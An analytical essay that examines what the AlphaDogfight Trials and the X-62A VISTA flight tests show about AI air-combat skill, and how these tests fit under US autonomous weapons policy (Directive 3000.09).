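# The AlphaDogfight Trials and the X-62A as evidence about autonomous weapons and AI speed

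## What the simulated contest and the test flights measured

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, held in 2019 and 2020, AI programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. On the last day, in August 2020, the winning program beat a US Air Force F-16 pilot in all five fights. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, set up the contest to prepare for a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE). ACE moved from the simulator to a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that software can fly while safety pilots sit aboard. In September 2023 an AI program flew the X-62A in mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. People now cite both events in arguments about autonomous weapons, human control over force and the speed of future wars, often as if they were one result, although they tested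 different things.

A dogfight is combat between aircraft close enough to see each other. Pope, Ide and colleagues, who built the Lockheed Martin entry, write in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2023) that ACE started with dogfights because pilots have to master the basic manoeuvres before they can go on to harder missions such as escort or attacks on air defences. DARPA's stated aim was to raise pilots' trust in automated combat systems, and the dogfight was a convenient first problem.

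The leading programs learned to fly by reinforcement learning. A program of this kind, called an agent, receives a description of its situation and returns an action, here a movement of the aircraft's controls. Its designers do not tell it which action is right. They attach a number, the reward, to what happens next, and the agent repeats the task until it has found behaviour that collects a great deal of reward. The resulting rule, from situations to actions, is its policy. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

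r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. Pope and colleagues set γ at 0.99. Their agent moved the controls 50 times a second, so a reward one second away counted for about 60% of an immediate one. Throughout training the agent has to divide its attempts between actions that have paid before and untried ones that may pay more. This takes a very large number of attempts, most of them bad, and a simulator that runs faster than real time can supply them.

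### The rules of the AlphaDogfight Trials

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), written by APL staff, describes them. The eight teams were Aurora, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech, a mix of small companies, one university institute and one very large defence contractor. Work began on 30 September 2019. In two-day trials that opened on 19 November 2019 and 28 January 2020, the teams' agents fought opponents that APL had written. These ranged from a dummy called Zombie, which flew straight and level at a fixed speed, to an agent that had learned by playing against earlier copies of itself. When the pandemic delayed the finals, APL added an online round in May 2020 in which the teams' agents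 fought each other for the first time. APL broadcast the finals live on 18–20 August 2020.

Each fight pitted one aircraft against another. The contest simulated the aircraft with JSBSim, an open-source flight model that Pope and colleagues rate as far more faithful than the simplified simulators common in earlier research. Each agent set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle directly rather than choosing among ready-made manoeuvres. It did this 50 times per simulated second for at most 300 seconds, so a full-length fight took 15,000 rounds of control inputs.

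At every step, the simulator gave the agent the position, velocity, orientation and remaining health of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. No real radar, camera or pilot's eye provides information this complete and exact. DeMay and colleagues list "perfect state information" among the unrealistic features of the contest.

Nor did anyone fire a gun in the ordinary sense. Each aircraft carried in front of its nose an invisible weapon engagement zone, a cone with an aperture of 2 degrees that began 500 feet ahead and ended at 3,000 feet. An opponent inside the cone lost health automatically. At a distance of d feet the loss per second was

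D(d) = (3000 − d) / 2500 for 500 ≤ d ≤ 3000, and zero otherwise.

The rate was therefore 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. It was also 0 at distances under 500 feet. The cone was about 105 feet across at its far end and 17 feet at its near end, so an agent had to hold its nose within roughly one degree of the target. The formula had no term for the flight time of shells, the scatter of a burst or the ammunition left. The list of controls had no trigger either, so shooting consisted only of pointing accurately at the right distance.

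A fight ended when one aircraft's health reached zero. An aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet, the simulated ground limit, lost at once. If both were still flying after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

### The results of August 2020

The teams fought APL's agents on the first day of the finals and each other on the second. The top four advanced to a knockout on the third day. Each knockout match had 20 fights with neutral starts, meaning neither aircraft began with a positional advantage. Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13–2, Heron Systems beat Aurora 17–2, and Heron beat Lockheed 16–4 in the final. DeMay and colleagues attributed Heron's success to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front. Lockheed's team counted 7% more hits for its own agent than for Heron's in the final, but its agent's hits came from longer range, where the formula assigned less damage to each.

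Heron's agent then fought a pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, the Air Force's advanced school for its best F-16 pilots. Banger sat in a mock cockpit wearing a virtual-reality headset. APL had designed the headset's display with current and former pilots to give the human information comparable to the agent's: gauges for range, closing speed and relative altitude, a marker that pointed to the opponent when it was out of view, and a red flash whenever the pilot was taking damage. Heron's agent won all five fights, which began from neutral starts at different altitudes. It won mostly with quick kills at the merge, when two aircraft flying at each other meet. Banger lasted longest in the fifth fight, where hard turns out of the plane of the engagement helped the pilot survive the first passes.

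Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's second-placed agent, like Heron's, beat a human pilot 5–0. It played a best-of-five match against a graduate of the same weapons course as Heron's opponent, and won with shots from head on and from the side. The two teams had trained their agents separately, so the result does not depend on one design. But both matches used the same simulator, scoring rule and perfect information, so the second win does not show how much those conditions contributed.

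### From the simulator to the X-62A

An agent trained in a simulator learns the simulator's physics, which never exactly match a real aircraft's. Lockheed's team had a smaller version of this problem within simulation. When they moved a trained network to a different type of graphics processor, identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about 0.000001. At 50 control steps a second, the differences compounded until the simulated F-16 flew a different path, and some wins became losses. The team suspected hardware rounding and eliminated the symptom by training the agent on numbers cut to six decimal places, with its control commands cut to two.

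According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper that introduces a simpler combat simulator for researchers, ACE first ran tests with the agent and the aircraft both in software, then tests with real flight hardware connected to a simulated aircraft, and then live flights. Johns Hopkins APL wrote the software layer that connected the agents to the X-62A. The laboratory says its work on that layer included simulated weapons, training rules and safety protocols, and that its engineers checked the rules in software before flights.

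The first flights with AI agents in control took place on 1–16 December 2022 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flight tests in that period, which it shared with DARPA. Some of the agents came from ACE and others from AFRL's own programme. Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* reports that four companies supplied the ACE agents. Space War's *ACE program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the move from simulator to aircraft took less than three years.

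Test flights revealed problems with the agents' behavior that had gone uncorrected in simulation. In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, one of the companies involved, says pilots on the early flights noticed that an agent closed too aggressively when it lined up a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and the engineers added it to the training. The company says later flights were more precise and safer. Because it sells such software, it has more reason to present this as a quick repair than to acknowledge, as it does, that simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one".

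By September 2023 the team was ready to fly against a human. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, gives the fullest official account. Across 21 test flights, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The X-62A's dogfights against crewed F-16s began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, as seems most likely for a nose-to-nose pass, they were a little over a second from meeting.

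That is a demanding situation for a realistic test of control, but less demanding than the contest, because the 2023 flights never came near the distance at which the simulated agents did the most damage. At a range of 2,000 feet, the simulator's formula gave only 0.4 units of damage a second. Lockheed's team saw Heron's agent press its head-on attacks at ranges below 800 feet, where the rate is nearly 0.9.

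Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could disconnect the AI independently. Kohler reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the agents flew acceptably under supervision, but it covers only the dogfights, not all 21 flights, and Kohler gives no count of smaller breaches of the training rules. The agent had no live weapons, since the shots were simulated. It also did not have to find its opponent with its own sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* lists real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries among the things the X-62A did not include.

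DARPA has not said who won the X-62A's dogfights. ACE's programme manager, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, declined to tell reporters the outcome because it was classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The 5–0 score comes from the simulated contest, not these flights. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told Kohler that seeing the programme as only about dogfighting "misses the point", because the lessons about testing such software apply to any task an autonomous system might have.

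On 2 May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, rode in the front seat of the X-62A (U.S. Air Force, *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*). *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes manoeuvres at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet. The flight was a demonstration. It showed that the Air Force's leadership trusted the aircraft with a passenger, but it produced no published score.

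### Real sensors and ordinary F-16s

Later work on the aircraft has aimed to fill the gaps in the 2023 tests. Through 2025, in a project called Have Remy, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin built agents to evade incoming missiles. According to Aerospace America, they trained the agents in simplified simulations with randomised conditions, then checked whether the skill carried over to the X-62A. Randomising keeps an agent from relying on the details of any one simulator, and Lockheed's AlphaDogfight team had named it as a next step years before. *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (The Aviationist, 2026) repeats the company's claim that its engineers could test a software update and send it to the aircraft within hours.

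The largest change was in sensing. In April 2026 the X-62A carried an infrared search-and-track pod, which follows other aircraft by their heat, and an AI agent used the pod's live data to fly 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet trainer over eight flights. The Air Force made the tests public on 4 August (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Lockheed Martin told Ryan (2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*) that earlier autonomy tests had relied more heavily on simulated target information. This time the pod tracked the real aircraft, and the agent used the track to move into what *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) calls tactical intercept positions.

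The intercepts partly answer the complaint about perfect information, but they don't repeat the dogfight with real sensors. An intercept ends when the aircraft reaches a useful position, and Ryan doesn't mention any evasive flying by the T-38 or say how many attempts the 27 successes took. There was only one target of interest, and the pod was already tracking it.

A parallel set of flights tested an agent from an outside supplier and rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports the tests but not how often the rules were triggered. The Air Force plans to add a radar next.

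Until 2026 all of this depended on a single aircraft. On 16 July DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a control kit. The jet is one of several converted under a programme called VENOM. The kit automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit, watches the agent and can switch between human and AI control. DARPA calls this arrangement "human on the loop", the usual term for when a person supervises and can step in but does not approve each action.

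The VENOM aircraft will serve DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which aims at combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that mock dogfights under AI control had become routine by September 2026 and names combat at longer range as the next step. This problem is much less like the one in the simulator, because agents in AIR will have to work with several others, on incomplete and uncertain information, in conditions that drift from those they trained on. Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, who was managing the programme for DARPA at the time of the VENOM announcement, said that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI".

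An attack involves finding a target, choosing it, manoeuvring against it and firing. The table shows how much of this was done by software in each test, and what people did meanwhile.

| Test | Sensing | Choice of target | Manoeuvre | Firing | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight Trials, August 2020 | Exact data from the simulator | None: one opponent per fight | Agent, 50 control inputs a second | Automatic damage inside the zone; no trigger | No role in the rules |
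| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | No real-world sensors | None: test plan set a crewed F-16 as opponent | Agent, under training rules | Simulated | Safety pilots aboard, able to disconnect the AI |
| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | Live infrared track | None: test plan set a T-38 as target | Agent, to an intercept position | None reported | Crew aboard |
| VENOM F-16 flights, 2026 | Kit automates the jet's sensors; use by the agent not reported | None reported | Agent | None reported | Pilot aboard, able to switch the AI off |

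## Does the result show AI exceeding human skill?

Writing on AI risk often cites the 5–0 score as evidence that machines have overtaken people at a skill pilots spend years learning. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites it in support of the claim that lethal autonomous weapons "may become vastly superior to humans". It says that an AI agent "outperformed experienced F-16 pilots in a series of virtual dogfights", including the 5–0 win. The score is correct, but the plural "pilots" is imprecise. Heron's agent beat one pilot, Banger, in that match, and the other pilot who lost 5–0 was fighting Lockheed's agent. A more important problem is that the passage doesn't mention the agent's perfect state information. Without that detail, "outperformed" sounds like a judgment on air combat in general.

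Other writers use the same match to support different claims. *AI Versus Ace*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites it in arguing for a ban on autonomous weapons and warns that an arms race "seems inevitable" without one. A newsletter from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI-Piloted Fighter Jets*, correctly says that the agent won "five times out of five" and uses the result to suggest that Chinese reports of similar wins could be true. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) concludes only that an AI can provide "precise aircraft maneuvering that may surpass human abilities", which is close to what the contest measured.

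Some of the boldest wording came from DARPA. On the day of the match, Col. Dan Javorsek, who ran the ACE programme, told Fortune (2020) that the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers". Seven months later, his conference slides, *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (Javorsek, 2021), listed as "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance will lose to opponents who have it. The only air-combat result on the slides was the 5–0.

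Software had already beaten a fighter pilot in simulation before 2020. Pope and colleagues mention an agent, described in a 2016 paper, that used a different method to defeat a weapons-school graduate in an Air Force simulator. Marginal Revolution's *AI Downs Fighter Pilot* (2016) argued that competition would quickly push AI into positions of responsibility, while firms and governments had an incentive to write piecemeal fixes where AI control needed general solutions. Most of the doubts below don't affect that argument, because it only requires AI to be good enough to adopt, not better than the best pilots.

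### How the agents learned

Lockheed's agent is the better documented of the two finalists. An untrained agent can learn almost nothing from the contest's score alone, because it hardly ever points its nose within a degree of an opponent and so earns almost no reward. The team therefore used shaped rewards, which give extra points for behaviour likely to lead to a good shot.

Two angles did much of the work. The track angle θ is zero when the agent's nose points straight at the opponent. The adverse angle φ is zero when the agent sits directly behind the opponent's tail. With both in degrees, one shaped reward was

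r = (θ/180 − 2) · S(φ) − θ/180 + 1

where S is a smooth switch, close to 0 when the agent is behind the opponent and close to 1 when it is in front. Behind the opponent, the reward is therefore about 1 − θ/180, which rises as the nose comes on target. In front, it is about −1 wherever the nose points.

Pope and colleagues trained three specialist policies:

- The control-zone policy used the reward above. It learned to settle behind the opponent, in the region where no manoeuvre can shake off a pursuer.
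- The aggressive shooter had a penalty that depended only on where its nose pointed, and it earned more for close shots than for distant ones.
- The conservative shooter had the same pointing penalty but earned about the same for a shot at any range. It learned to keep scoring steadily and to avoid being hit from any distance.

The two shooters were rewarded no less for being in front of an opponent than behind it, as long as the opponent's nose was not pointed at them. Both learned to attack from every side, including head on.

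The learning method, soft actor-critic, also rewarded variety. It maximised the expected sum of rₜ + αHₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t, Hₜ measures how unpredictable the agent's choice of action is, and α sets the weight given to that unpredictability. This discourages an agent from settling on the first tactic that works.

Each specialist took up to a month to train. The team then froze all three and trained a fourth policy, the selector, for up to a week. The selector chose ten times a second which specialist would fly the next five control steps. It used the specialists differently against different opponents, and in tests it did at least as well against each opponent as the best single specialist.

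A good deal of human knowledge about dogfighting went into this agent. It began training against easy scripted opponents, and once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added stronger ones, including earlier versions of the agent and imitations of rival teams' entries. Besides self-play, it faced thirty opponents, and the schedule favoured those it found difficult. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched replays while the team revised the specialists' rewards.

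Some of that knowledge may be why Lockheed lost the final. Its agent's reward for a shot included a factor that fades out below 1,000 feet, and at 800 feet the factor is 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.02. The contest's own formula gave closer shots a higher value, down to 500 feet. In training, Lockheed's agent therefore had almost no incentive to take the very close shots with which Heron's agent did so much damage. DeMay and colleagues describe this as a general risk of reward shaping, because the developer specifies part of the solution in advance, which limits the agent's ability to find the best one.

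Heron disclosed less. Ben Bell, its senior machine-learning engineer, said in a question-and-answer session reported by Tech Monitor that the final agent had trained against 102 others with different rewards and network designs. The company used no hand-written expert rules. Brett Darcey, its vice president of research, told Janes that Heron used reinforcement learning for everything from controlling the aircraft to making tactical decisions.

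Heron's agent almost certainly trained for about 4 billion control steps, not 4 billion dogfights. *AI Versus Ace* reports 4 billion dogfights, equal to about 12 years of experience, and DIGIT gives the figure as "over 4 billion simulations". Twelve years is about 380 million seconds, which would leave less than a tenth of a second for each fight. But Bell said in remarks quoted by Aviation Today that the agent controlled the aircraft at around 10 hertz, and 4 billion steps at that rate come to 12.7 years. At the contest's limit of 300 seconds a fight, that is about 1.3 million full-length fights, or more if most ended early, which is still far more practice than any pilot gets.

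### What a head-on pass rewards

Bell put the winning agent's control rate at 10 adjustments a second and estimated that most rivals made about 50. Bell thought the lower rate helped because it made the agent's flying smooth and allowed greater confidence that its path over the next few seconds would keep the opponent in the cone.

A worked example shows what the agent had to do in that time. Suppose two aircraft fly at each other at 800 feet per second each, so that they close at 1,600. The opponent is inside the weapon engagement zone from 3,000 feet to 500 feet, which takes 2,500/1,600, or about 1.6 seconds. That is 78 control steps at the simulator's rate and about 16 at Heron's. With perfect aim throughout, the damage is the contest's damage rate added up over the pass:

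∫ (3000 − d)/2500 · (1/1600) dd, from d = 500 to d = 3000, = 1250/1600 ≈ 0.78

Three-quarters of the available damage comes in the second half of the pass, below 1,750 feet, as the cone narrows to its minimum width of 17 feet. A pilot who turns away at 1,500 feet gives up nearly two-thirds of the damage, but a pilot who continues to 500 feet is three-tenths of a second from a collision.

Human pilots rarely practise head-on gunshots. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, Commander Price explains that training rules prohibit them because of the danger of collision. Price estimates that the firing window in a neutral head-on merge is around three seconds, longer than in the example, and still calls it a low-probability shot for a human. The pilot has to judge the target's plane of motion, its range and how far ahead to aim, while avoiding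 a collision.

The quick kills at the merge are strong evidence of precise aim under time pressure but weaker evidence of tactical judgment, by which pilots usually mean planning several turns ahead, managing speed and height, and deciding whether to fight at all. Bell told Sandboxx News in *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* that if the agent estimates a 51% chance of a kill going into a neutral merge, "it's going to take it". That is sensible in a contest where a loss is only one point, but an air force that accepted such odds would lose nearly as many aircraft as it destroyed.

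The fifth fight is the best evidence that the agent's advantage went beyond precise aim. Banger avoided an early kill and drew the agent into a long turning fight near the simulated ground limit, at 9 G, nine times the force of gravity, but the agent still won. Price was impressed by the agent's shooting and by how efficiently it kept its speed and height throughout the match. However, the fifth fight is only one fight, and precise aim probably helped the agent finish it.

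### How much five wins can prove

If Heron's agent had a fixed probability p of beating Banger in each fight, and the fights were independent, its probability of winning all five was p⁵. Setting p⁵ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.55, so with 95% confidence the match rules out only win rates below about 55%. An agent with a 60% chance of winning each fight would win all five about 8% of the time.

The five fights were probably not independent, either. The rules did not allow the agent to change, but Banger had watched the earlier rounds and could change tactics between fights. Banger survived longer in the fifth fight, which may be a sign of learning, and five fights are too few to show how a twentieth would have gone. More fights against Banger would still be weak evidence about other pilots.

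The margin of victory makes the evidence stronger than the score alone would. Price counted 15 valid gun shots by the agent over the five fights and none by the human, which would be surprising if the two were nearly equal. The "15-0" in Scharre (2023), *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, probably comes from this count. Fifteen independent wins would put the lower bound on the agent's win rate at 82%, but several shots in one fight are not separate wins.

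Lockheed's agent lost the final to Heron's 4–16, then beat a different human pilot 5–0, the same score Heron's agent got against Banger. The short matches against humans therefore did not reveal the large difference in strength between the two agents. In Lockheed's own tests, the version it entered won 191 of 300 fights and lost 57 against an early version of itself and two of its specialists flying alone. Some of those fights started from bad positions, and the opponents were strong, but the results show that an agent can sweep a human expert and still have much room to improve.

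The outcome of a single fight could also depend on tiny rounding differences, which had nothing to do with tactics but turned some of Lockheed's wins into losses. That is a good reason to judge an agent by its win rate over hundreds of fights, which is how Lockheed's team tested its own versions.

### Was the match fair?

Critics of the match object first that the simulator gave the agent exact data. Maj. Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor who used to fly the F-16, told Sandboxx News that the hardest part of a dogfight is perceiving what the opponent is doing from small changes that foreshadow the next move. The agent did not have to do this. The organisers reply that they built Banger's display to match the agent's information. This only partly answers the complaint that the human knew less, because a person has to find and read a gauge, while the agent receives the same number directly.

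A related complaint is that Banger flew in a virtual reality headset, which Bell conceded put the human at a disadvantage. But sitting in a chair also spared Banger the physical strain of the 9 G turns in the fifth fight. Price once held 9 G for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, then "went home and took a nap". The agent was not subject to this strain either, but it could not take advantage of that by turning harder because, according to DIGIT, it had to stay within what a human could perform in an F-16.

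The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) reports that when taking head-on shots, Heron's agent sometimes veered away within 100 feet of a collision, although training rules normally keep pilots 500 feet apart. No such rule would protect anyone in a war, but the distance also matters in combat because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris. The contest's damage formula did not include debris, so the agent could take these shots without that risk.

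The agents had also trained for one scoring rule in a very simple setting. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* lists missiles, radar, wingmen, fuel, and rules of engagement among the things it left out. Price accepts most of this but thinks the AI's advantage in aiming would carry over. Tracking a target for a missile is not much different from tracking it for a gun, and Price is "pretty confident" that an AI with the same cockpit data as a pilot could take a valid missile shot faster.

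The best reply to all these objections is that later agents flew real aircraft, and by 2026 one was using live sensor data. Those flights show that learned control works outside the simulator, but they are weaker evidence that it exceeds human skill. Fortune (2024) reported that some AI versions on the X-62A were "already beating human pilots" but gave no score, and DARPA has kept the outcome of the 2023 dogfights classified. According to Sandboxx News' *The Air Force's dogfighting AI is already roughly equal in skill*, Secretary Kendall judged the AI roughly comparable to pilots with 2,000 to 3,000 flying hours. Few F-16 pilots have more experience than that, but rough equality with them is still well short of the superiority that the 5–0 score suggests.

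### Inhuman tactics and brittle agents

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thinks the way the agent fought is a more useful lesson than whether it was better. It "fought differently", taking shots from the front that human pilots avoid, though nobody had programmed it to do so. Scharre compares this to AlphaGo's unexpected moves in Go and the wildly varying bets of Libratus, a poker program. In each case, superhuman precision or calculation allowed a strategy that people could not use. On this view, militaries should stop thinking of AI as a copilot and experiment to learn where its unusual behavior helps.

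Lockheed's published rewards both support and qualify this. Lockheed's agent also learned to attack head on, so the tactic was not specific to Heron's design. But both teams were training for a contest that rewarded accurate pointing at close range and had no penalty for debris or ammunition use. We still don't know how well the tactic would work with a real gun. The X-62A's published dogfights, flown under training rules at 2,000 feet, did not test it.

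Scharre also describes the weaknesses of such agents. OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the computer game Dota 2, won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games. Yet when an audience picked a poor set of characters for it, it kept to its usual tactics and played badly. Its designers also had to rework the model whenever the game's makers changed the rules. Human players occasionally found gaps in Libratus's play, which its developers fixed overnight. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Tony Wang and colleagues, reports a starker weakness in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games by steering it into positions it misjudged, and people could learn to use the same strategy.

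Contests in the physical world show that skill learned in simulation can nonetheless transfer to real aircraft. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a race in Abu Dhabi, navigating with a single onboard camera. In one respect this is a clearer demonstration than the AlphaDogfight Trials, because the drone was not given exact data. However, a race does not test how an AI handles deception. FLYING's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight* describes a contest closer to air combat. Chinese military researchers reported that an AI flying a small unmanned aircraft had defeated another such aircraft controlled by a person on the ground. The remote operator lacked the view and feel of the aircraft that a pilot in a cockpit has.

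The evidence from 2020 is also old for this field. AI in general has advanced so far since then that a statement reproduced in Import AI, signed by people at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, says the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". A weakness in Heron's agent is therefore poor evidence about what a new one could do. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* reports that DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base after the trials and let other pilots try to beat the agents. Hundreds of fights there, against pilots with time to look for weaknesses, would test for superhuman skill much better than five fights against one pilot.

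## Does it show that weapons can do without human control?

Opponents of autonomous weapons and the people who fly the X-62A draw opposite lessons from these events. Opponents see a program that outfights a pilot as a step toward machines deciding whom to kill. The newsletter *AI Versus Ace* used the 2020 match this way when it argued for a ban. The Air Force presents the flights as proof that engineers can test such software without accidents. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, told Kohler that the team had "fundamentally changed the conversation by showing this can be executed safely and responsibly". DARPA has mostly talked about teamwork, and its stated aim was to get pilots to trust automated systems enough to fight alongside them.

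*An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reports that Frank Kendall, after flying in the X-62A in May 2024, had seen enough to trust the AI, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons in war. This is Copp's paraphrase, and Kendall also said that there would always be human oversight when weapons are used. The two statements are consistent if oversight means supervising the machine rather than approving each shot.

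The flight gave Kendall little evidence about launch decisions, however, because the AI never had to work out whether the other aircraft, a crewed F-16, was an enemy. In about an hour, the AI's aircraft pulled 5 G and came within 1,000 feet of the other jet. The AI chose its own tactics, and neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to Task & Purpose's *An AI-piloted F-16 flew the Air Force’s top leader in a dogfight*.

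Copp contrasts Kendall's remark with a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross about "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software". Task & Purpose similarly quotes a joint statement by the Red Cross's president and the UN Secretary-General: "Human control must be retained in life and death decisions." That statement dates from October 2023, six months before the Air Force announced the X-62A's dogfights, so it was not a reply to them, and the journalists made the connection themselves.

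Campaigners can make their case for a treaty without the dogfights. Human Rights Watch (2023) published its criticism of US policy seven months before the X-62A first fought a crewed jet. When treaty talks stalled in November 2026, the director of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, based the argument on weapons already in use on the battlefield. The argument for a treaty is therefore only slightly weaker if the 5–0 score proves less than people think.

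### What US policy requires

US policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack, though many people believe it does one or the other. The policy, Directive 3000.09, was first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023 as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not contain the phrase "human in the loop".

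The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, but it may find, track, identify and rank possible targets, and time its own fire. The distinction depends on who chooses the target, regardless of who flies the aircraft or releases the weapon.

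In air combat, an operator can select a whole group, such as "a particular flight of enemy aircraft", but not a general class, such as every aircraft of one model. A weapon that can pick its own targets counts as autonomous, not semi-autonomous, even when a supervisor is watching and can override it or switch it off.

The directive's central rule for both classes is that a weapon's design must let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not define which levels are appropriate. A commander might exercise that judgment well before an attack, by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against which targets.

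The testing duties are more specific. A system must work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. If it can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and retest if the software changes after the first operational tests. These duties are meant to minimise failures, but the directive defines minimising as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

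Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding. The officials must verify seven points each time, among them the room for human judgment, the plans for or results of testing, and a legal review. The directive exempts several kinds of system from this process:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by engaging objects rather than people, such as a gun that shoots down incoming missiles;
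- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming them.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

It is hard to judge how much the review restrains anyone. Shortly before the 2023 update, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* argued that the review was rigorous because no part of the department had even tried to pass it. The lack of attempts could equally mean that developers kept their designs inside the exemptions. The Pentagon has also said little about which systems it has reviewed, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 text clarified the process without adding major limits, and Human Rights Watch called it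 an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks.

### The three tests under the directive

None of the three best-known tests involved an autonomous weapon as the directive defines the term. The 2020 agent was a program in a simulator, and the X-62A carried no live weapons in 2023 or 2026. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. It is more useful to imagine each system with a real weapon and the same division of labour between people and software.

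In 2020 the agent did not have to choose a target, because each fight had only one opponent. The rules gave no one a way to stop the agent, and no one used force. Suppose an air force put the agent in a real fighter, wired the gun to fire whenever the target was in the cone, and had an officer assign it one enemy aircraft. The fighter would manoeuvre, aim and shoot without help. It would still count as semi-autonomous under the directive, because the officer had selected the target, so it would not need the senior review. But it would have to meet the directive's design rules, and an agent that its operators could not switch off would fail them.

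The test plan for the 2023 flights specified the target, a crewed F-16, and the shots were simulated. With live missiles and an opponent assigned in advance, the X-62A would again have been semi-autonomous. Safety pilots could disconnect the AI, which was a large practical difference from 2020 but would not affect the classification. Even a version that picked its own targets could have flown experiments without the second approval, because the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests and experiments.

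The infrared intercepts of April 2026 were closer to the work of an autonomous weapon in one respect, because the aircraft followed a real jet with its own sensor instead of relying on outside data. But the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to acquire and track targets itself. The test plan had already specified the T-38 as the target, the crew was aboard, and the agent's task ended when it reached a useful position. An armed version with the same instructions would still have been semi-autonomous.

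A fighter ordered to patrol an area and attack any aircraft its software judged hostile would need both rounds of approval. It would no longer be engaging a group that someone had picked out, and the exemptions for defensive systems would not cover a hunt for enemy aircraft. The directive does not forbid officials from granting approval, and none of the published tests shows how well an agent would do the job.

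Some analysts think these definitions are out of date. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides what to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring a targeting program under the directive before anyone connected it to a missile. The dogfighting agents would fit even this broader definition poorly, because their task never included selecting targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers a smaller update of the existing terms.

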